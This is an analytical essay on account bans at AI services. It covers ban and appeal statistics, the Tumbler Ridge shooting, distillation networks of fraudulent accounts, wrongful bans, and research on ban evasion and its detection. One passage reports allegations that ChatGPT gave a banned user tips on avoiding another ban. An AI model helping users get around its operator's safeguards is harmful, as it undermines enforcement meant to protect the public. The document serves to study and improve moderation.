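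In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI announced updates for cases where risk emerges over time through subtle cues. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* describes a specialised model that writes brief factual notes about relevant earlier context, which help ChatGPT tell a harmless request from a dangerous one. The notes are temporary, and OpenAI doesn't intend them for personalisation or long-term memory. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. This suggests the notes don't make ordinary conversations worse, but it doesn't show how much abuse they prevent.

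A useful record of violations would have to be one that users can't erase or avoid, so ChatGPT's ordinary memory would be a poor choice. Users can delete memories, turn the feature off, or use Temporary Chats, which neither draw on existing memories nor create new ones.

That is also why a lasting record would reduce users' privacy. People tell assistants about their illnesses, their fantasies and their worst moments, sometimes because they believe they can delete the conversation afterwards. The record would keep some of that material against their wishes, and a hacker or a court order could expose it. Errors would last longer too. A crime novelist wrongly flagged for their research might get more cautious answers in every later chat, without knowing why.

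A company could reduce the damage by storing only the date and type of each violation and deleting the entry after a few weeks. But the model would then have less information about what the user had been trying to do, and a user could wait until the entry was deleted.

### Asking people to reconsider

A measure that is easy to get around may still work on people who act on impulse. The best evidence comes from *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021), which tested a prompt shown to Twitter users who were about to post an offensive reply. The prompt displayed the draft and let the user edit it, delete it or post it unchanged. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company paid for the study.

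The experiment ran for six weeks from February 26, 2021, and covered 219,052 users who wrote at least one English reply that Twitter's classifier rated as offensive. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the prompt up to twice a day, and the rest never saw it. The classifier seems to have been accurate enough, since in an earlier check a majority of human reviewers agreed that 95% of the replies it flagged were toxic.

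Users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. The researchers examined 100 of the edited replies and found that 37 were less offensive than the originals, 60 were equally offensive, often with asterisks added to a swear word, and three were more offensive. So of every 100 prompted replies, users cancelled about nine, toned down about eight and posted the other 83 or so roughly as offensive as before.

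Over the six weeks, the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies per person, 5.80 against 6.20. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompt didn't drive people away. The prompted group also had 12.9% fewer users who wrote five or more offensive replies, based on the paper's counts of 8,232 against 9,450, although the paper's discussion gives the drop as 20%.

The same counts give the share of people at each stage who went on to write another offensive reply during the experiment, whether or not they posted it. This share is close to a return rate.

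| Offensive replies written so far | Wrote another, without prompts | Wrote another, with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 52.9% | 50.8% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 67.0% |

The prompt lowered the rate by only one or two percentage points at each stage. The rate also climbed steeply in both groups, probably because occasional offenders dropped out early and left the habitual ones behind, as in the model of repeated bans. The prompts can't have caused the climb, since half of these people never saw one.

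Habitual offenders, who saw five or more prompts during the experiment, cancelled 11% of their replies at the first prompt, the same share as people who saw only one. With each further prompt, users became more likely to post their reply unchanged. Katsaros and colleagues suggest changing the prompt's wording or design to keep it effective.

An assistant could show a similar prompt before a user sends an insulting message or starts a new chat after an ended one. It would probably reduce cruelty less than Twitter's prompt did, because a private insult to a chatbot has no human target and gives the user less to regret. It would probably deter someone seeking dangerous information even less, since they may have planned the request and could take the prompt as a hint to reword it. Twitter's users could also dismiss the prompt with a single click. A compulsory wait would still delay users who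 had grown used to the prompt, but the experiment did not test one.

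## Account bans on AI services

A ban closes all of a user's conversations and prevents them from starting new ones on that account. The user can appeal, give up, move to another service or come back through a different account. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people do each. The evidence consists mainly of ban totals, a few documented cases and complaints from users who believe they did nothing wrong.

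### From a flag to a ban

Enforcement usually begins with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* mentions classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models (which work through a question in steps before answering). OpenAI also accepts reports from users and outsiders, but these can't help much with private chats, which nobody else sees unless the user shares them.

Most flags probably don't end in a ban. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the model's reply. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat, and it bans accounts for egregious behaviour in a "very limited set of circumstances". OpenAI's help page *Why Was My OpenAI Account Deactivated?* lists repeated violations despite warnings as a separate reason for closing an account.

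OpenAI is stricter about child sexual exploitation. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes users who tried to get the model to write sexual stories about minors by presenting them as fiction. The company bans accounts for this and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children if apparent abuse material is involved. Its experts review an exchange only after a classifier flags it, which limits how many private chats they read but also means they can't catch what the classifier misses.

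AI companies close or suspend some accounts for reasons other than abuse. OpenAI may deactivate an account if the owner doesn't complete an identity or age check, and may temporarily suspend an account that someone seems to have broken into. Anthropic closes accounts that violate its Supported Region Policy, which restricts where people can use Claude.

Users banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can appeal. OpenAI emails them an appeal link and asks for the account's identifiers, any relevant context and, if someone may have hijacked the account, the dates and any unrecognised charges. At Anthropic, an appeal is the only permitted way back, because the company's policy forbids users to "circumvent a ban through the use of a different account", with no exception for people who think their ban was a mistake.

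Anthropic prohibits using several accounts to avoid detection, automating account creation and paying for accounts with stolen cards, but it doesn't forbid simply having two. A banned person's second account may therefore look exactly like an ordinary one until Anthropic connects it to the first.

### What the ban totals count

Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million, nearly eight times the total for the second half of 2025. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the company's figures.

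| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals upheld | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

These are counts of accounts, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many people held them. A hundred bans could mean that a hundred people each lost one account or that five people each lost twenty.

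The jump in 2026 could mean that more people abused Claude, perhaps because more people used it. It could also mean that banned users returned more often. In the simple model of repeated abuse, raising the return rate from 0.6 to 0.95 produced almost seven times as many bans from the same 100 users. Or Anthropic may have caught returning users faster. If it closes each replacement account after one day instead of ten, a user who keeps returning gets far more bans while doing less harm.

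Anthropic's child-safety figures offer some direct evidence of better detection. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described only hash matching and gave a total of 613 pieces of reported content for the half-year. By the first half of 2026 the company also had a classifier for previously unidentified material, and this classifier accounted for 2,018 of its 15,079 reports. Hash matching accounted for another 12,614, however, so the new tool explains only a small part of the increase. (The comparison is rough, because the company switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports.)

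The grounds for the bans counted in the totals may also have changed. The August 2025 page gave violations of the Usage Policy as the reason for bans. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its consumer terms, its commercial terms and the Supported Region Policy. The new wording may only describe existing practice, but if it added new kinds of bans to the count, the later rows of the table measure something broader than the earlier ones.

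Automated sign-ups could also explain part of this jump in bans, since a spammer can open thousands of accounts and lose them within hours. They probably don't explain all of it, because people who run throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, yet appeals rose almost as fast as bans and stayed near 3.5 per 100 bans. Unless spammers had started to appeal in bulk, or other users had become much more likely to appeal, many of the additional bans must have affected people who wanted their accounts back.

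The number of bans suggests that software made most of the decisions. Over six months, 11.4 million bans come to about 63,000 a day. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each one, Anthropic would need roughly 650 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Reviewing the appeals at the same speed would take about 23 reviewers.

Anthropic could make its ban totals much more informative by also publishing the share of banned accounts it had linked to an earlier ban and the typical age of replacement accounts when they were banned. The share would give a minimum estimate of how many banned accounts belonged to returning users, and the age would show roughly how long it takes to ban a returning user again. OpenAI does not appear to publish a comparable worldwide total of bans, although its transparency page counts government requests for user data and child-safety reports.

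### Violators as paying customers

Customers whose use violated Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic recorded this revenue before it limited or ended their access. The estimate comes from the company's October 26, 2026 filing for its initial public offering, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

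The estimate doesn't measure how much abuse there was. A second EconoTimes article, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, reports that the estimate covers breaches of commercial terms as well as usage policies, so it could count a firm that resold access without permission alongside a fraudster. It also appears to include everything the flagged customers paid, even for permitted work, but it leaves out violators Anthropic hasn't caught and people on free accounts, who paid nothing.

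Even so, the figure gives some evidence of how long violators go unsanctioned. A company that stopped every violator at the first forbidden request would earn almost nothing from them. For violators to account for 5% of revenue, they must have kept their accounts for a long time, spent heavily in a short time, or both. Anthropic cautions in the filing that finding and responding to breaches can take time.

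Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement systems in August and September 2026 and expects violators' share of revenue to shrink. A smaller share could mean that violators had left or that they had returned undetected through replacement accounts, which Anthropic acknowledges some users could do. Money from a replacement account counts as ordinary revenue until the company recognises the account. The expansion should also raise the ban total for the second half of 2026, whether or not abuse increased.

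Anthropic warns in the filing that enforcement could reduce revenue and make results less predictable. That gives the company a financial reason to be slow or lenient with big customers. The warning is a reason to want independently checked figures, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic has been slow or lenient.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented failure of a ban on an AI service is the Tumbler Ridge case. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the British Columbia town, according to the authorities: two relatives at home, then five students and a teacher at the secondary school. About two dozen others were injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but missed a second one.

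In the February 26 letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026) explained how OpenAI reached its decision. An automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not refer it to the police. OpenAI's standard at the time for reporting a user was therefore stricter than its standard for banning one.

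OpenAI's system for spotting returning users missed the second account. The company found the account only after learning the attacker's name, and then passed it to the police. The role of the name suggests that the account contained information linking it to its owner, although O'Leary did not explain how OpenAI made the connection.

O'Leary promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of repeat violators, prioritizing the most dangerous, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. It would also set up a direct contact with Canadian police and point distressed users to local support. The letter set no target for how many returning users the improved system should catch, so it will be hard to judge whether OpenAI has kept that promise.

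OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for police referrals before the letter. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account to police under the new criteria. The change matters for bans because police can reach a user whom closing an account does not stop. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police.

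Much of what has come out since then consists of allegations. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes lawsuits that victims and their families filed in April. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI separately over copyright. One complaint alleges that the ban was a one-off deactivation that was easy to get around, and that OpenAI's help page said people with deactivated accounts could register again immediately with another email address. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to discuss specific allegations but said the company had strengthened its safeguards.

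If the help page did contain that advice, OpenAI was inviting banned users back while using another system to try to keep them out. The company's later, narrower guidance in *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* lets people who deleted their own accounts reuse the same email address after 30 days, but not people whose accounts OpenAI deactivated. This guidance doesn't establish what the company told users in 2025, and blocking one address wouldn't stop a person who has another.

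Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on September 2. Their central allegation is that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this, saying that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, had no part in the decision and that the investigators do not report to Lehane.

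British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). The same week, Mother Jones published what it says were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the magazine did not disclose its sources.

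According to MobileSyrup's summary of that article, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT reportedly gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. If that is true, OpenAI's model worked against the company's own enforcement system. Training a model to refuse such requests should be fairly easy, but the information may be available elsewhere, so refusals alone wouldn't keep banned users out.

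The case shows that OpenAI's detection of returning users could fail even when lives were at stake, but not how often it fails. Suppose 10,000 people banned for violent content tried to return and the system caught 99% of them (both figures are invented). It would still miss 100, and the public would probably hear only about one who went on to kill, while banned users who gave up would go unreported.

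The case also does not show what would have happened with a more effective ban. According to Bond, OpenAI said the attacker opened the second account after losing the first and kept talking to ChatGPT. One question in the lawsuits is whether those conversations contributed to the attack. If the attacker had been shut out of ChatGPT, they might have dropped the plan, used another assistant or carried on without one. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that perpetrators often get past technology companies' restrictions and keep refining their plans. That is a reason to take a second account seriously, though these experts only see people who went far enough to attract their attention.

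### Networks of accounts

The Tumbler Ridge attacker needed only one more account. Organised groups may run thousands, and losing one hardly interrupts them.

The largest published example involves copying a model through distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. Anthropic also said one proxy network, a service that passes customers' requests through accounts it controls, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers, which made the copying harder to detect.

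The simple model of repeated abuse doesn't fit such a network, because it assumes a user with one account at a time. Suppose instead that each account lasts T days before a ban and that the operator needs d days to replace it. On average, the share of accounts working at any moment is:

T/(T + d)

If each account lasts ten days and takes one day to replace, the network keeps about 91% of its capacity. With 20,000 accounts, the company would close about 1,800 a day, or 330,000 in half a year, which is nearly half of all the bans Anthropic reported for the first half of 2025. These times are invented, but they show how a single operator could account for a large share of reported bans while keeping most of its access.

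Detecting accounts faster, so that they last only one day, would cut the network to 50% of its capacity. Closing all the accounts together may help more. If a mass ban forced the operator to spend 30 days rebuilding, capacity would fall to 25% even with the original ten-day lifetime. The company might have to leave the accounts open longer while it traced the whole network, but even if that doubled their life to 20 days, the operator would keep only 40% of its capacity. Investigating the network first therefore looks better than closing accounts one by one if the harm during the wait is tolerable, as it may be with copied answers but is not with a planned attack.

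State-linked groups can be much smaller. In February 2026 OpenAI published details of accounts it had banned, including some linked to Chinese law enforcement and some used for romance scams. Claims Journal (2026) describes a small set of accounts, probably from China, whose users asked for information about people in the United States, online forums and the locations of federal buildings. They also asked for guidance on face-swapping software and generated emails in English to state officials and policy analysts. Closing these accounts would add very little to a total of millions of bans, but the people behind them may have been more dangerous than thousands of spammers.

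Reuters reported that the people running several of the banned accounts had used ChatGPT alongside other tools, including social media accounts. A ban removes only one of those tools, so it may slow the operation without ending it. The same limit applies to the cluster of accounts that OpenAI closed in August over the covert Russian campaign.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many of the groups it banned in 2026 came back. That number would also be hard to measure reliably, because OpenAI can recognise a returning group only by linking its new accounts to old activity, and a group that hid those links would be counted as new. Anthropic's published case is clearer, because a network with thousands of accounts has replacements ready before the first ban. The return rate for such an operator is close to 1, so the effect of bans depends on how much money and time each replacement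 takes.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Faster and broader enforcement also catches more innocent people. In June 2026, OpenAI closed some accounts by mistake. In *Account Deactivated*, a forum thread that rvarella started, a user asked whether anyone had managed to restore an account or recover their data. Someone, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, replied that a known issue had caused the mistaken deactivations, that the company had fixed it, and that anyone still locked out should open a support ticket.

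OpenAI does not appear to have said how many accounts the error affected. In a related thread, also titled *Account Deactivated*, a forum member linked the error to June 5 and said it had affected many users. Another user had already appealed and opened a ticket without success, and suspected that people with large followings got their accounts back more easily. A few complaints can't establish that such favoritism exists, and some people who say they are innocent will have broken the rules. But the error itself seems beyond dispute, and rvarella's post suggests that some appeals were rejected before the error was resolved.

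The frustrated user asked whether ordinary people would now have to create a new account. That is a natural response to a wrongful ban, particularly for somebody who needs the assistant for work and can't wait for an appeal. But it counts as ban evasion under Anthropic's policy, so the company could close the second account for a real violation even if the person had done nothing wrong on the first.

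Wrongly banned users make it harder to measure how often abusers return after a ban. They may have better reasons to come back than anyone else, and when they do, they have no abuse to resume. A company that treated everyone with an account linked to a banned one as a repeat offender would overestimate how many abusers return and punish some people twice for its own mistake. To avoid this, it would have to check what each person did with the new account.

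Account theft creates a similar problem. If someone breaks into an account and uses it for fraud, the owner appears responsible and loses access, while the thief moves on to another stolen account. OpenAI asks for the dates of any suspected break-in, which lets owners explain what happened, but only if they noticed it.

When violations are rare, even an accurate detector can produce many wrongful bans, because innocent users vastly outnumber abusive ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 100 million users, of whom 1% are abusive, and its detector catches 90% of the abusive users and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would correctly flag 900,000 users and wrongly flag 495,000. If every flag led straight to a ban, about 35% of the bans would be wrongful. If human reviewers dismissed nine out of ten false flags and kept all the correct ones, the share would fall to about 5%.

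Anthropic's figures on appeals might seem to give the real share. In the first half of 2026 the company upheld 11% of appeals, so perhaps 11% of its bans were wrongful. But only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and innocent people presumably appeal more often than guilty ones. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, and a is the probability that a wrongly banned user appeals, then:

wrongful bans = successful appeals / a

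The answer depends almost entirely on a, which nobody has published.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| Half | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| One in ten | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5%, the average for all banned users | about 1.2 million | 11% |

The share of appeals upheld equals the share of wrongful bans only in the last row, where innocent people are no more likely to appeal than guilty ones. The true rate is probably lower than 11%, but it could be several times the 0.4% in the first row, because some innocent people won't see the email, won't think an appeal is worth the effort, or will just open another account.

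Reviewers also make mistakes. They may reject an appeal from an innocent person who can't prove it, or restore the account of a guilty person who gives a convincing explanation. A successful appeal might also mean the company gave the user a second chance after a minor offence. The numbers of appeals received and decided in a half-year may not match exactly, since a company can receive an appeal in June and decide it in July.

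The rise in the share of appeals that succeeded, from 3% to 11%, is still a warning sign. Appeals grew almost eightfold between the last two half-years, but successful ones grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have become more generous or more careful in reviewing appeals. Or its newer detection may have caught a larger share of innocent people, which would be unsurprising given that it banned nearly eight times as many accounts. Anthropic could test this by having experienced reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. A few thousand would be enough to estimate well what share of bans were wrongful.

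For less urgent violations, a company could suspend the account first and ban it only after a person has reviewed the evidence. A suspension would stop the suspected abuse as quickly as a ban, but an innocent user would lose a few days of access instead of the whole account, and would have less reason to open a second one.

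## How often banned users return on other platforms

Wikipedia publishes its edits, block log and moderators' investigations, so researchers can follow what sanctioned users do next. There have also been experiments on a few games and social platforms. None of this research measures the share of permanently banned people who return, though some of it comes close.

### After a temporary block

*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors of the English Wikipedia after their first temporary block. Moderators had blocked them for personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing or edit warring (repeatedly undoing other editors' changes). The researchers left out spammers, vandals and anyone with less than a month of activity or fewer than eight comments, because people who open an account only to cause trouble have no reason to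 reform.

Within a week, 15.4% of the blocked editors were blocked again, and within six months 38.5% were. About 30% stopped taking part in discussions within six months, a third of them during the block. No further block was recorded for 47.7%, but that figure includes people who left, so fewer than half stayed and followed the rules.

The paper's introduction gives the six-month figure as 18%, which doesn't fit its other results. If 52.3% of the editors were eventually blocked again, and half of those within 32 days, then about 26% must have been blocked again in the first 32 days alone.

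Blocks of more than a day were no better at preventing new offences than shorter ones, and 30% of editors quit within a month of a long block, compared with 24% after a short one. But moderators choose the length and may give longer blocks to worse offenders, which could hide a benefit of longer blocks.

How editors felt about the block seemed to matter more. Blocked editors can still write and appeal on their own talk page. Those who apologised there were less likely to offend again, while those who challenged the moderators with questions such as "Why was I blocked?" were more likely to. Moderators shortened the block for 15% of blocked editors, typically by 22 hours, and these editors reformed significantly more often than the rest.

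Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that people comply when they think the system has treated them fairly. Another possible explanation is that moderators are good at picking editors who would have reformed anyway, since they mostly grant appeals to people who admit fault and promise to stop. The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlational.

### Longer suspensions and second accounts

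*In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two experiments from July and August 2024 on Roblox, a platform where people build and play games together. Roblox assigned suspension lengths at random, which avoided the problem of moderators choosing them. All three authors worked for Roblox at the time. The experiments excluded children under 13 and the most serious violations.

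| Users | Suspensions compared | Reoffended after shorter one | Reoffended after longer one | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 511,304 with a first violation that month | 1 hour and 1 day | 27.0% | 25.2% | −6.7% |
| 262,745 with a second violation that month | 1 day and 3 days | 47.2% | 43.4% | −8.1% |

On Roblox, longer suspensions reduced reoffending slightly, and part of the reduction lasted. Three weeks after the suspensions began, reoffending was still 3% lower in the one-day group than in the one-hour group, and 5% lower in the three-day group than in the one-day group. The longer suspensions had no significant effect on the total time people spent on the platform.

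Reoffending depended far more on a user's record than on the length of the suspension. After a one-hour suspension, 12.8% of people with no earlier violations reoffended during the experiment, compared with 41.5% of those with five or more. Extending the suspension to a day cut reoffending by 12.6% among people with no earlier violations but by only 4.4% among the frequent offenders. A platform's average return rate can therefore be a poor estimate for either group.

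The experiments also show that a suspension can fail badly at keeping people out. During the hours when people with a one-hour suspension could play again but people with a one-day suspension could not, the one-day group's reoffence rate was only 33% lower. Their rate would have been zero if the suspension had kept them all out. In the comparison of one day with three days, the three-day group's rate was only 26% lower during the equivalent period.

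Gleason and colleagues conclude that users probably got around their suspensions by switching to alternate accounts. Roblox groups the accounts it believes belong to one person, so the researchers could count offences across the whole group. The count left out accounts that Roblox had failed to link, so evasion may have been more common than it suggests. But some of the counted offences may have happened before the suspension and reached a moderator late.

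Roblox used to give timeouts of up to 30 minutes for small but repeated chat violations. According to its *Safety Snapshot February* (2026), timeouts now last from five minutes to several days, depending on the number and severity of the offences.

How soon a sanction follows an offence may matter as well as how long it lasts. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024) compared sanctioned and unsanctioned players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II in early 2023. Moderation reduced cheating, offensive chat and similar behaviour by up to 70%, and disruptive players played up to 12% fewer matches a day. Moderation within three days of the offence worked better than moderation a week later. However, the sanctions weren't randomly assigned, and if some players moved to accounts the researchers couldn't link to them, both effects would look larger than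 they were.

Players interviewed for *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (2026) said that bans were easy to get around, especially in free games, and wanted the offending person punished, not just the account. A former repeat offender in *Addressing interpersonal harm in online gaming communities* (2022) thought bans made little sense where a new account is free. But moderators in the same study said that some offenders stop after a warning or stay away after a ban. We can't tell from a handful of interviews how common either response is.

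### Warnings before a suspension

A warning takes nothing away from the user, so any effect must come from what the user thinks will happen next. In *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested this on Twitter in the summer of 2020. They picked 5,754 people with new accounts who had recently tweeted words from a list of hateful terms, then waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. Twitter suspended 59 within two weeks.

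The researchers had already saved lists of these people's followers. They chose 4,327 followers of 27 suspended users. Each of these followers had used hateful terms in at least 3% of their recent tweets. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of six warnings. They sent each warning as a public tweet from an account they had created, which had about 100 followers. The tweet told the recipient that Twitter had suspended someone they followed and that hateful language could get them suspended too.

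In the following week, the share of warned users' tweets that contained hateful terms fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of 7% before the experiment, a drop of about 10%. The most respectful wording may have reduced the share by 15% to 20%, but the differences between the six versions were too small to be sure. No version made people more hateful. The improvement had gone a month later, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021).

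A week is short, but the warnings came from strangers who couldn't suspend anyone. Yildirim and colleagues think an official warning might work better, but they caution that it could also provoke a backlash, which their own warnings did not.

In *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users*, Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025) describe a more recent experiment with official warnings on Pigg Party, a Japanese service where people chat through avatars. This experiment is closer to an AI company's situation because it included private messages. A machine-learning model identified users at high risk of committing or suffering violations linked to sexual grooming. For 138 days in 2022, the service sent up to 200 of these users a day a message saying that the way they played might get them into trouble, along with three safety rules. The warned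 group had about 12,800 high-risk users, and a control group of about the same size received no message.

Violations by women fell by 22% in the first two weeks and stayed 11% to 16% lower until the twelfth week. The message had no significant effect on men. The researchers used the avatar's gender as a stand-in for the user's. Women who received the message twice also committed fewer violations for four weeks, but a third message had no detectable effect on anyone.

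These results are less encouraging for deterrence than the 12 weeks suggest. A child whom a predator persuades to send photographs counts as a violator in this data, so the improvement among women may partly reflect potential victims becoming more careful. Takano and colleagues suspect that more of the predators were men, and the men did not change. The researchers couldn't tell whether the third message failed because people had stopped paying attention or because those who still qualified for it were hard to influence from the start.

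### Who comes back after a ban

The most detailed research on actual ban evasion is *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022). It starts with Wikipedia's public records of sockpuppets, which are accounts that one person secretly runs alongside others. By March 2021, moderators had identified 19,395 groups of such accounts, and the researchers merged those that overlapped, leaving 18,707.

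A person can run several sockpuppets at once without evading any ban, so Niverthi and colleagues searched each group for accounts opened after another account was banned. They paired each banned account with the next account opened in its group, unless another account's ban fell closer to that opening. This produced 32,661 pairs. To stop prolific evaders from dominating the results, they kept only the earliest pair in each group, leaving 8,551. Wikipedia had eventually banned both accounts in every pair.

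Those totals imply that the groups with at least one pair averaged 3.8 pairs. In the simple model of repeated abuse, people who had already come back once had a return rate of about 0.74 after each further ban. A few extremely persistent people could be raising that average, and it doesn't measure how many banned users come back the first time.

The researchers then compared the original banned accounts with accounts that moderators had banned the same week but had not linked to evasion.

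| Median before the ban | Users who came back | Users with no known return |
|---|---|---|
| Time active | 18 days | 4 hours |
| Edits | 15 | 3 |
| Pages edited | 7 | 1 |
| Gap between edits | 7 hours | 3 minutes |

The people who came back had also been less blatant than those who did not. They swore less and used fewer sexual words, and reviewers found one or two offensive usernames in a sample of 100 of them, compared with seven to nine in a sample of the others.

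One explanation is that people return when they care about something on the site. Someone who has spent 18 days arguing over seven articles has a reason to come back, whereas someone who vandalises one page in an afternoon may forget about it by the next day. Another is that moderators can more easily recognise a person who has made more edits. A vandal with three edits could return every week without anyone noticing the connection, and would then count as a user with no known return. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the data can't separate them.

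The median successor account opened just under five days after the ban, although some people waited many months. The median successor lasted three and a half days before its own ban, compared with 18 days for the original. A person who was repeatedly banned and returned at these median intervals would have a working account about 42% of the time. In 32% of the pairs, however, the successor lasted longer than the original.

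Banned users who returned under new accounts went back to the same subjects. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of pages that both the old and new accounts had edited by the number that either had edited. This ratio averaged 0.12 for true pairs and 0.0001 when they paired the original with an unrelated banned account. True pairs also had more vocabulary in common (0.118 against 0.046), but that difference was much smaller.

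### Predicting, detecting and matching evaders

Niverthi and colleagues used these patterns to train simple statistical classifiers for three tasks, and tested each classifier on newer accounts than those it was trained on. They report most of the results as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen evader a higher score than a randomly chosen non-evader. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would have an AUC of 1.

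The classifier for predicting which banned users would later evade their ban had an AUC of 0.78. Most of its predictive power came from editing history, which alone gave an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 for the language of the edits. For early detection, a classifier used a new account's first three edits to predict whether it was the successor of a particular banned account or belonged to an ordinary newcomer, with an AUC of 0.85. The AUC was higher, at 0.90, for distinguishing evaders from other offenders after moderators had caught the new account misbehaving.

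The last step was to match a known evader with the right banned account. The classifier ranked about 50 recently banned accounts from most to least likely. Each ranking scored 1 if the true match came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score, called the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), was 0.97, so the true match came first at least 94% of the time. A random ordering would have had an MRR of about 0.09.

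That result is impressive, but this was a fairly easy version of the problem because the correct match was always among the 50 candidates. A real moderator may have to compare a new user with thousands of banned accounts, and the user may match none of them.

A detector with a high AUC can also produce many false alarms. Niverthi and colleagues collected 10.9 million ordinary Wikipedia accounts, or about 1,270 for each of their 8,551 pairs. If a detector caught every evader in those pairs but wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary accounts, it would flag about 13 ordinary accounts for every evader. The researchers therefore say that moderators should not punish anyone on suspicion alone.

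Later work suggests that sockpuppet accounts on Wikipedia are still hard to detect. Baamer and Boicu (2025), in *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia Using Machine Learning and Voting Classifiers*, tested seven kinds of classifier on about 116,000 accounts and reached 88% accuracy. Their published scores suggest that about 86% of the accounts fell into a single category, in which case giving every account that label would have been almost as accurate. They also warn against relying on an earlier team's 99% accuracy, because that team put accounts belonging to the same person in both the training data and the test data. Its classifiers may have learned to recognise those particular people rather than sockpuppets in general.

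### The returners nobody catches

Researchers can count only the returning users whom somebody has recognised. If r is the true return rate and c is the share of returners that the platform recognises, then:

measured return rate = c × r

Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 figure from Reddit that moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. On a hypothetical platform with the same detection rate, a measured return rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 50%, and the measured rate could not exceed 10% even if every banned user came back. Measured rates are therefore normally lower bounds, except on platforms that often mistake different people for the same user, for example because they share an internet connection. These false matches raise the measured rate.

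A sample of known evaders has the opposite problem. The researchers chose the 8,551 pairs because the users in them had come back, so the sample makes evasion look like the normal response to a ban. Dividing the number of evaders by the number of banned users doesn't give a return rate either. The evaders would make up 13% of the total if combined with the 55,027 accounts in the comparison group, but would come to 0.6% of the 1.35 million records of banned accounts from which the researchers drew that group. Both figures depend on which accounts the researchers left out, and both count undetected returners as people who gave up.

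The evaders moderators catch are also unlikely to be typical. Those who return to the same articles and repeat the same behaviour are the easiest to spot, so the sample probably exaggerates how closely new accounts resemble the banned ones and how quickly moderators stop them. A classifier trained on this sample may do worse on evaders who escaped notice. Niverthi and colleagues also deliberately excluded people who evaded a ban but behaved well after returning.

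Research on temporary blocks has the same limitation. If a blocked Wikipedia editor abandons one account and opens another, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil count that editor as having left, so some of the 30% they counted as departures may have returned within a week.

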